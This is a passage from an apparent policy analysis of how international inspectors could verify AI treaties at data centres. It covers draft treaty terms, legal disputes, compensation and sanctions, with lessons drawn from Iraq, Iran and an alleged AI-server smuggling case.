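Two features of the statutes are worth copying. The nuclear statute bars environmental and workplace-safety officials from joining a visit to a private site, so a host need not fear unrelated fines. The chemical weapons statute lets companies sue the US government for harm caused by the international inspectors, including the theft of trade secrets. A host that could recover its losses from its own government would have less reason to resist, although compensation could not restore the secrecy of a stolen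 model.

### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let only individual inspectors into certain areas. Inspectors can agree to test samples only for listed chemicals, so they do not learn a company's other recipes. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspected violation in another way.

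These methods work well for counting chips. If the tenant at the campus turned off its screens and covered its customers' names, inspectors could still read the serial numbers on the servers. But they would struggle to find out what the chips are doing, because the evidence is on the computers that the host has logged off.

Random selection has a simpler trade-off. Suppose the campus has 20 halls of equal size and the tenant is running a forbidden project in one of them. If inspectors may choose five halls at random, they have a 25% chance of choosing the one with the project. With 15 halls the chance rises to 75%, but they also see three times as much of the tenant's legitimate business.

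Inspections can reveal even less if inspectors stay outside. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Scher and colleagues add that the treaty allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles, and in some cases x-ray them, but not to enter the factory. This approach would be a good way to detect servers leaving a data centre, but it would not detect a training run, since the finished model can leave through a cable or on a small disk.

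A more promising approach is to have a machine examine the secret and report only the result. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on instruments that could measure a classified weapon component and display only whether it passed a test. They built prototypes, but no treaty has used them. The verification servers that re-run a host's work could similarly report only "match" or "no match" and then erase the model. Inspectors would not need to read the host's code, but both sides would still need to trust the server.

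A treaty also needs a way to decide what counts as a secret. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors and the inspected state negotiate the extent of access on the spot, during the limited time allowed for the inspection. An AI treaty should settle the main limits before inspections begin. For example, it could guarantee inspectors access to serial numbers and ban them from copying model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

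### Two draft AI treaties

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

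States would have 120 days to find these chips and bring them into declared facilities, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, so the tenant at the campus, which replaces servers every week, would need to schedule replacements at least 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, which would stop anyone from stealing working chips by reporting them as broken.

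States would accept "continuous on-site verification" of how the chips in the declared facilities are used. Methods could include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work. If these could not give enough assurance, the host would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

That last rule reverses nuclear practice, under which the IAEA may not ask a state to stop operating a plant without an explicit decision by the agency's board. It makes the host bear the cost of immature technology. Most methods for checking what chips compute are not ready, so the rule might apply to many sites at first. Switching off all 71,000 chips at the campus would cost about $1.24 billion a year at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The draft's defence is that superintelligence could kill everyone, and anyone who accepts this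 will find the cost small. A government that does not accept it would probably want a less drastic default, such as limits on the connections between chips.

This draft and a companion version, *Article X*, also provide for challenge inspections. The companion appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI. The two drafts have nearly identical rules on entry but differ on who can order it.

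| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Automatic, unless three-quarters of the council object | Consensus of the council, initially the US and China | Majority of the council |
| Time until entry | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives | 24 hours after the council calls the inspection | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection |
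| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory | 20 in each party's territory |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff | A team that both sides approve | Agency officials whom both sides approve |

The consensus rule is a serious weakness. If the United States suspected a site in China, an inspection could go ahead only with China's agreement, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with continuous monitoring and by leaving each country free to use its own intelligence services, but neither measure gets inspectors into an undeclared building. The companion's majority rule is better on a large council, but with only two members, a majority would also require both votes. Once the council had enough other members to decide, a simple fix would be to exclude the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

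Even if inspectors could enter within 24 hours instead of 108, they could be too late to catch a training run. If the campus's chips matched the H100 and ran at half their maximum speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in about eight hours. The tenant could complete three forbidden runs before the inspectors entered, then delete the evidence. Challenge inspections are therefore more useful for finding hidden chips, which take longer to move, than for catching a particular run. Detecting runs at a large site depends on equipment that is already there.

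During the 24 hours, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This would help detect chips carried out in bags, but it goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention. A US court would probably have doubts about foreign officials searching American employees without a warrant. US officials could carry out the searches under a domestic statute instead.

The cap of 20 inspections a year protects states from harassment but could also help a state that cheats. If a state built one secret data centre and 59 convincing decoys, inspectors using all 20 inspections would have a one in three chance of reaching the real one that year. A better rule might exempt from the cap any inspection that follows up a confirmed violation.

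### Whether the drafts bind private owners

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places almost every duty on states. Each party "ensures" that its chips are in monitored facilities, and "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. But the draft does not require a state to pass a law on entry or installation, notify the host, obtain a warrant or compensate anyone.

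The treaty would require states to enact or amend laws to punish people who carry out forbidden research. Article IX of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the same duty. Extending this duty to site access would take one more sentence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a general duty of this kind, which requires members to adopt whatever national measures they need to carry out their obligations.

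In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the US chemical weapons statute as a precedent for how a state might control private industry. They also suggest that the United States could bring chips into monitored facilities by taking them and paying compensation. Even with the power to take a server, it would remain unsettled whether foreign officials may search it.

The omission may be deliberate, since constitutions differ and treaties usually leave such details to each country, but it is risky when the deadline for entry is 24 hours. A state that had ratified the treaty but not passed the statute could truthfully tell inspectors that it had no power to open the campus. The treaty should therefore take effect for each state only after that state has shown that its officials can compel entry and installation, including in leased buildings.

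Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) comes closer to solving this problem because it starts with domestic law. National regulators would first require companies to report on their use of computing and would eventually inspect data centres. An international agency would certify these national systems, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. A private owner would face its own country's regulator under domestic law, and the government would have to create the necessary powers before the country could import the chips.

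This approach would be slow, and Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades. It also gives the agency little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or over China as it learns to make its own. A certificate is less reliable if the government that runs the inspections is itself hiding a training project, so international inspectors would still need a right to visit some sites.

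### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, want to avoid the politics of accusation. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. Institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

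One proposal would create an international inspectorate with a monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. An unusual pattern in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. The proposal's figures support having institutional inspectors, but they record only what negotiators chose, not which choice worked better. The automatic trigger has no comparable track record.

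The network's success would depend on its rate of false alarms. If it checked 1,000 sites every day and falsely flagged a compliant site once in every 1,000 checks, it would trigger about one unnecessary inspection a day. Limiting these to 20 a year would require no more than about one false alarm in 18,000 checks. No published measurement suggests that power readings are nearly that reliable. The agency could reduce visits by first asking the host for an explanation, but this would give a hostile host time to prepare.

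Under US law, however, an automatic trigger has an advantage that Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not mention. A threshold fixed in advance could count as one of the neutral criteria for an administrative warrant, but a rival government's accusation could not. Congress would have to write this into the statute, because one copied from the chemical weapons law would still require probable cause.

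In the Uppsala proposal, Andersson Sundén and colleagues list getting inspectors into a private building as work still to do, along with calibrating the triggers and recruiting staff. Recruitment may be hard, since they estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 or more. Judging whether a re-run has been faked might require a top AI researcher, though counting servers doesn't.

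### US–China talks

As of 3 December 2026, the United States and China were not publicly negotiating anything like these drafts. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding) and notes that they include no verification or enforcement.

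In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

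The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Even a written agreement would be difficult to verify by inspecting data centres, because the number of chips in a building does not show who makes a military decision. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

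Further progress would require both governments to want it more than they do now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they consider AI security a lower priority, but that this could change as the risks become more pressing. The AI incidents of 2026 have drawn attention to those risks, but so far they have led to a hotline rather than inspections.

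The incident channel may need domestic legislation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Such a law would give each government a list of companies with legal duties to it. It would not grant physical access to data centres, but a later statute on inspections could build on it.

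## Resolving disputes and responding to refusal

Treaties, licences and warrants can give inspectors a right to enter a data centre, but the host can still object, and someone then has to settle the dispute. Chips can be removed and logs deleted during the dispute, so even a correct ruling may come too late to help.

### Who decides

A host and an inspectorate can disagree about whether access is lawful, how far it may go, what inspectors may copy or publish, who pays for an outage, and whether a device caused damage. The table gives the likely US forum for each dispute. The times are rough estimates, except for the 15-day and six-month limits, which come from arbitration rules and a federal statute.

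| Dispute | Likely forum | First useful ruling | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether access is lawful | Federal district court | Hours or days, for a warrant or temporary order | Months, or over a year with an appeal |
| How far it may go | The same court, or a technical referee if a statute creates one | One day to two weeks | Weeks or months |
| What inspectors may copy or publish | The same court | Days, for a temporary ban on disclosure | Months |
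| Who pays for an outage | Arbitration between companies; Court of Federal Claims for a taking | 15 days from an emergency arbitrator under International Chamber of Commerce rules | About two years in arbitration, often longer in court |
| Whether a device caused damage | The agency responsible, then a federal district court | Up to six months for the agency's answer | One to several years |

Disputes about money can wait until after the inspection, but other disputes need at least a provisional ruling before inspectors enter or remove anything. A judge can easily decide whether a warrant covers a locked cage, but may struggle to decide which cable a network tap should go on. A statute could give an engineer one day to settle technical questions like this and let a court correct mistakes later. A specialist tribunal like the one for British telecoms equipment would also work, if it ruled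 much faster.

Arbitration binds only the parties that agreed to it. The landlord and tenant of the 100 MW campus could arbitrate over who pays for a power cut, but their arbitrator could not order the inspectorate to leave.

In the EU, the regulator decides and the courts review its decision afterwards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models and handles cases that may end in a fine. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must state the technical means and a time limit. It can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, a power that comes closer to covering data centres than the AI Act's own wording does. But only the model's provider has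 a duty to give access, and an implementing regulation cannot create a right of entry that the Act lacks.

A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, where cases often take about a year and a half. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

The regulation also usually lets the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts see the Commission's documents without redactions, but they may not show them to the provider. At the campus, the same arrangement could let the tenant's outside experts test evidence that contains a co-tenant's secrets.

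### How quickly a site could empty

If 40 workers each removed two eight-chip servers an hour, the campus would lose 640 chips an hour, or 15,360 a day. In 108 hours, the longest a state can take to admit chemical weapons inspectors, it would lose 69,120 of its 71,000 chips, and the last server would leave after 111 hours.

Both the number of workers and their speed are assumptions. Keeping forty people working around the clock would take 120 workers in eight-hour shifts, and each shift would have to move at least eight tonnes of servers an hour. Liquid cooling pipes would slow them down. At half the speed, they would remove about 34,600 chips in 108 hours, so a quick ruling would still save a lot of evidence.

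A host is unlikely to remove every server, because it would lose its business. It would more probably remove the ones that incriminate it. At the same speed, removing 89 servers, or 1% of the total, would take 67 minutes. Even the 24 hours in the draft AI treaties would be far too long to prevent that.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a separate procedure for complaints between states. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but the draft sets a shorter deadline because AI moves quickly. Even so, workers removing hardware at the assumed speed could empty the campus before the five days were up. A state that suspects removal would need someone watching the site before it complained.

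### Holding the position until somebody rules

A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same period without the host's consent. An inspectorate could ask the court for several measures that would keep the evidence in place without a ruling on who is right.

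Watching the exits places almost no burden on the host. Guards at the loading dock would notice eight tonnes of servers leaving every hour, but to catch individual chips they would also need permission to search people.

Sealing the data halls protects the chips better and lets the servers keep running. The main drawback is that technicians can't make repairs. At the campus's assumed rate of 17 repairs a week, 51 servers would be out of service after three weeks. If the failures were evenly spaced and each affected only one server, the host would lose about $206,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Staff would still need a way in for a fire or a coolant leak. People could also still delete files or continue a forbidden training run remotely.

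An order to preserve logs depends on the host obeying it. The court could make disobedience easier to prove by requiring the host to hand over a cryptographic hash of each log on the first day. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The host would keep the logs themselves, so it would reveal no secrets. If a log later went missing or changed, the inspectorate could use its hash to prove it. The hashes would not show whether the logs were accurate to begin with.

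A neutral custodian could instead hold a copy of the logs, or even the disputed servers, until the ruling. US trade-secret law already allows something similar. In extraordinary cases, a court can have officers seize property without warning its owner and keep it in the court's custody. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days. The party that asked for the seizure must provide security, and the owner can sue if the seizure was wrongful.

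Those safeguards would suit AI inspections, but the law is meant for property such as a laptop or disk, not a hall of running servers. A custodian holding copies of valuable models would also attract thieves. It would be safer to keep the copies at the campus in a room with two locks, where the host holds one key and the custodian the other.

### What speed costs in fairness

A dispute over Donald Trump's Twitter account shows how quickly a US court can enforce a demand. On 17 January 2023, a special prosecutor served Twitter with a search warrant for the account's data, Law & Crime reports. A separate order forbade the company to disclose the warrant. Twitter wanted the courts to settle its objections to the secrecy order before it handed over the data, but the district court refused to wait.

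Twitter finished handing over the data in February, just over three weeks after receiving the warrant and three days after a court-ordered deadline. The court fined it $350,000 for the delay. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld the fine and the lower court's refusal to wait, but not until July. Twitter only had to send copies of records, so the case is a limited guide to data centres. The workers in the example could empty the campus in about a quarter of the time Twitter took.

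If Twitter had won its appeal, the court could have refunded the fine but could not have undone the disclosure to prosecutors. Requiring a host to comply before its objections are heard is therefore reasonable for a chip count, since serial numbers reveal little, but much harsher for copies of a model. A custodian could hold those copies unread until the court rules.

Shutting down all the chips on the campus for 21 days during an investigation would cost about $72 million at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $206,000 for sealing the doors. Baker and colleagues list a shutdown among their possible responses to ambiguous evidence, as an emergency measure for extreme cases. If one in four such suspicions proved correct, three innocent hosts would lose a total of about $215 million for every violator caught. If the campus had 20 equal halls and the inspectorate knew which one to suspect, shutting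 down only that hall would cost $3.6 million.

The cheaper measure may be enough if someone is suspected of smuggling chips out, but not if the host may be training a dangerous model. How much unfairness to accept depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Compensating hosts that turn out to be innocent would spread the cost more fairly. It might also make an inspectorate reluctant to order a shutdown even with good evidence, particularly if the money came from its own budget.

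Under the EU rules, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. But if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show a violation.

The article on interim measures sets no expiry date and does not mention a prior hearing, although the EU's general right to be heard may require one. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked in April for stronger rights of defence in the draft rules. Its members have an interest in slower enforcement, but adding an expiry date would be sensible because the regulator would have to justify a measure again while the provider waits for a full decision.

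### Who pays for outages and damage

An electrician fitting a meter could accidentally cut the power to one hall. If every chip on the campus is working on the same training run, the whole run may stop. Suppose the host saves a snapshot every hour and needs 30 minutes to restart. On average, it would lose 30 minutes of work done since the last snapshot and another 30 minutes restarting, so the accident would waste 71,000 chip-hours, worth $142,000.

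Service credits under private contracts might cover little of this loss, or none if the contracts excuse interruptions caused by a legal order.

A host could find it hard to recover its losses from the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim for negligence by federal employees. A host would first have to submit its claim to the agency responsible, and could normally sue if the agency rejected it or did not answer within six months. The Act does not cover mistakes by independent contractors, who might install much of the equipment. It also excludes many policy decisions, such as whether to put taps in a working data centre. A host could therefore recover nothing under the Act if the installers interrupted its business despite working carefully.

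Congress could avoid many of these cases by paying hosts a fixed rate for each lost chip-hour, without requiring them to prove negligence. A host might then exaggerate its losses, so the inspectorate would need power readings and job records from before and after the outage to check its claim.

It is harder to determine whether a device damaged equipment, because servers also fail on their own. If one server in ten needs repair each year, a hall of 445 servers would average about 0.86 failures a week. The chance of at least two failures in a week is about 21%, so two failures in the week after an installation would be weak evidence that the device was at fault. The chance of at least five is about 0.2%. Five failures would be strong evidence of an unusual cause, but that cause could be a power surge unrelated to the device.

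Before installation, the host and the installers could jointly record each server's temperature, error rate and network speed, then repeat the measurements afterwards. A statute could presume that the device caused any new fault that appeared within, for example, 48 hours of installation, unless the inspectorate showed otherwise. The government would pay for some faults that the device didn't cause, but both sides would spend less on expert witnesses.

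### Responses to continued refusal

A refusal does not always call for a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious part of the site more closely, and only then using more intrusive checks than the rules normally allow. If the host still refuses, a government can increase the pressure in several ways, which the table lists roughly in order of severity.

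| Response | Legal basis | Cost to innocent customers | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | Statute or court rules | None directly | A host protecting its customers' secrets looks guilty |
| Daily fines | Contempt of court, or a statute | Usually small | The wrong company may pay, but a court can order a refund |
| Loss of licence | A licensing statute, which the US lacks for AI computing | They have to move their work elsewhere | Customers may not return if the host wins |
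| Forced entry | A warrant under a statute that permits force | Small if the power stays on | Inspectors may see secrets they had no right to see |
| Power cut-off | A utility or emergency statute | Everyone on the circuit loses service | A sudden shutdown can destroy work and equipment |
| Seizure | A statute on forfeiture or requisition | They lose computing capacity and perhaps data | The government may owe billions |

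An adverse inference treats a refusal as evidence against the party that refused. If the tenant refused to open one of the 20 halls, the inspectorate could count the 3,550 chips in that hall as missing. This would be fair only if the tenant could have opened the hall and had no reasonable excuse. US federal courts are stricter about lost electronic evidence. They can presume that deleted files were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent, so a routine deletion would not be enough.

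Daily fines need to be large enough to matter. Twitter's fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. A flat $50,000 fine would be only about 1.5% of the roughly $3.4 million the campus could earn each day. A doubling fine would exceed the campus's daily revenue on the eighth day, but would total $52 billion after 20 days. The appeals court warned that such a schedule "generally would be improper without an upper limit on the daily fine", as ZwillGen reports. A statute could set the limit at a multiple of the site's daily revenue.

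The EU can also fine model providers for failing to provide requested information properly, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. This could include a provider that responded but left out what the regulator needed.

Revoking a licence is slower than forced entry and hurts customers more. US agencies must usually give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply first, though they can skip this if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it. Forced entry may not inconvenience customers at all if officers open a door and leave the servers running. A government that wants to protect customers might therefore use force first, even though it sounds harsher.

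Texas has used grid connections to put pressure on data centres without cutting off any that were running. In summer 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit projects waiting for a connection before any more went forward. *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) explains that the grid operator then sought permission to delay its planned 7 August announcement of which projects qualified. Companies that had done nothing wrong had to wait too. A similar pause because one host refused access would be quite unfair to the other applicants.

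Seizure needs clear authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills on his own authority to prevent a wartime strike. The owner would have a stronger claim for compensation if the government seized the chips rather than only stopping their use, unless a valid forfeiture law applied.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that violated the rules could face extra monitoring, an order to give up hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, other states could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities if they had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence. The treaty's Executive Council would review each such action, but the review could come after the action, too late to undo an airstrike if the evidence proved wrong. In the version published in July 2026, Scher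 and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### Claims by foreign owners

If a foreign company owns the campus, it may be able to bring a claim against the government before an international tribunal, as many investment treaties allow. *AI Data Center Buildout*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, cites a United Nations count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force at the end of 2023. The firm handles such claims, so it has an interest in making them look promising.

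Investment treaties commonly protect foreign investors from discrimination, arbitrary or unfair treatment, and expropriation without compensation. Depending on the treaty, a protected investment can be a lease, a permit or a loan as well as shares. A foreign lender with no control over access to the data centre could therefore have a claim if the government seized the chips that secured its loan.

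An ordinary inspection programme that applied equally to domestic and foreign hosts would be hard to challenge, since investment treaties do not generally stop a state from changing its laws. A host would have a better case if officials had made it specific promises. After Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy, investors who had relied only on the general scheme tended to do worse in arbitration than those with more individual assurances. A government that offers incentives for data centres should therefore include its right to inspect in the agreement that grants them.

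Temporary measures can also lead to liability if the government does little to end them. Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind farms because of scientific uncertainty, although the developer Windstream already had a contract to sell its power. A tribunal found that the government had done relatively little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in limbo. It awarded Windstream C$25.2 million in 2016. A government that ordered chips switched off until monitoring technology improved would face less risk of liability if it paid for the research and set dates for reviewing the order.

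States have several defences. Many modern treaties contain security exceptions, and some let the state judge for itself what its security requires. Tribunals may also accept genuine, non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, even if the treaty has no explicit exception. These defences would be weaker if inspectors cited AI security to justify visiting only foreign-owned sites. A tribunal may also dismiss a claim as an abuse of process if the company moved its ownership to a treaty country after it could foresee the dispute.

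*Huawei v. Sweden* may clarify how far a state can rely on a security argument. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is challenging Sweden's exclusion of its equipment from the country's 5G network auction. The case began in January 2022 and was still pending when the law firm Quinn Emanuel described it. Other cases the firm cites took from about three to more than eight years to reach an award. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall waited about nine years for a settlement over Germany's closure of nuclear plants, and received €1.425 billion of the €4.3 billion it had claimed.

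Tribunals usually award money rather than order a state to reverse its policy, so a claim would probably not keep inspectors out of the campus. But the possible cost could affect which sanctions a government is willing to use. Sealing the halls for three weeks would cost the host about $206,000, less than the arbitration itself would cost. Seizing all 71,000 chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, could lead to a claim for $2.1 billion.

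## Hosts that obstruct or deceive inspectors

Fines, forced entry and seizure address open refusal, but a host can also admit inspectors and mislead them, or use a dispute to gain time. The best-documented cases come from Iraq and Iran, where the host was a government. A data-centre company cannot use military force or expel inspectors from the country, but it can stall, move equipment and pressure its staff, as those governments did. Cases involving AI chips are more comparable to data-centre inspections, although most public information about them consists of allegations.

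### Iraq in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq had accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, but began obstructing them within weeks.

In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib for three days. By the time the inspectors got in, the equipment they were looking for had gone. They later found it near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks driving it away while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of machines for enriching uranium, and in July Iraq admitted that it had been running an enrichment programme. The delay gave Iraq time to move the equipment, but the move exposed the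 programme. A host might find it easier to move AI chips unnoticed, because several AI servers fit in an ordinary van, whereas some of the magnets from Iraq's enrichment machines weighed many tonnes.

In September 1991, a team led by the American inspector David Kay found documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials took some of them back and demanded the rest. The inspectors refused, so Iraq held the team in the car park for four days. The inspectors had satellite telephones, so the outside world knew what was happening. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Security Council threatened enforcement.

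In July 1992, Iraq refused to admit UNSCOM inspectors to its agriculture ministry, where UNSCOM believed there were weapons records. The inspectors waited outside for 17 days and left after threats to their safety. Another team later searched the building and found nothing relevant. By then nobody could tell whether Iraq had removed the records or they had never been there.

UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted to the programme in July 1995 but denied having put biological agents into weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons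 programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted more and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British airstrikes, and did not return for four years. In their absence, governments guessed at what weapons Iraq had, and the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 claiming that it still had banned ones. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. But Iraq had destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, so it could not prove that they were gone.

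An AI inspectorate should be careful about what it infers from obstruction. Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991 because it had something to hide, but it kept obstructing them after most of its banned weapons were gone. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regime could make failure to cooperate a violation in itself. The inspectorate could then penalise a host for refusing access to a site without claiming to know what was inside.

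### Iran's missing records

Inspectors in Iran lost access to a continuous record. The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA extra monitoring, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings, but it let most of the cameras keep running and promised to hand the recordings over if the deal was restored.

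In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran had 27 cameras removed. More than 40 others stayed in place because Iran's basic safeguards agreement, which was older than the 2015 nuclear deal, required them. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuge production and would not be able to restore it. New cameras could record future production, but they could not show how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime or where it had taken them.

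The break became more serious in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the agency's inspectors left. Some returned in August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By mid-November inspectors had made about a dozen visits to sites that had not been bombed, but none to the bombed enrichment plants, so they could not say where the enriched uranium was. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void later that month. This account describes the position at the end of November 2025, and later IAEA reports may supersede it.

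A gap in chip counts would be easier to repair at a data centre. If the cameras at the 100 MW campus stopped for 30 days, inspectors could recount all 8,900 servers in about 1,500 hours and compare the result with delivery and repair records. But they could not recover what the chips had computed, and in 30 days the campus could complete about 90 training runs of the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit. The inspectorate should therefore recount the chips after any gap in the counts, and treat missing records of computing as permanently lost.

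### The alleged dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and large quantities then went to China without a licence. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

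The defendants in this case allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels between machines. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance team, including for an audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies.

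The alleged deception began long before anyone visited the warehouse. As the orders grew, the company's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to the indictment as summarised in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits, arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

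Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but it is not a finding against the others. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it too. The judge had scheduled a trial for 2 November (ServerNews, *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*), so anyone citing the case should check for a verdict.

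The manufacturer's compliance team apparently suspected the right thing, since it stopped shipments and sent auditors. If the allegations are true, the team failed because people who stood to gain from the sales could influence who carried out the audit and what the auditors saw. An AI inspectorate that relied on a supplier's audits would have the same weakness.

Checks before delivery may be harder to fool. Within two weeks of the first indictment, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia told CRN they had failed its vetting and received no GPUs from it. Nvidia was defending its own record, but in this case nobody had to track down missing chips afterwards.

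### Megaspeed

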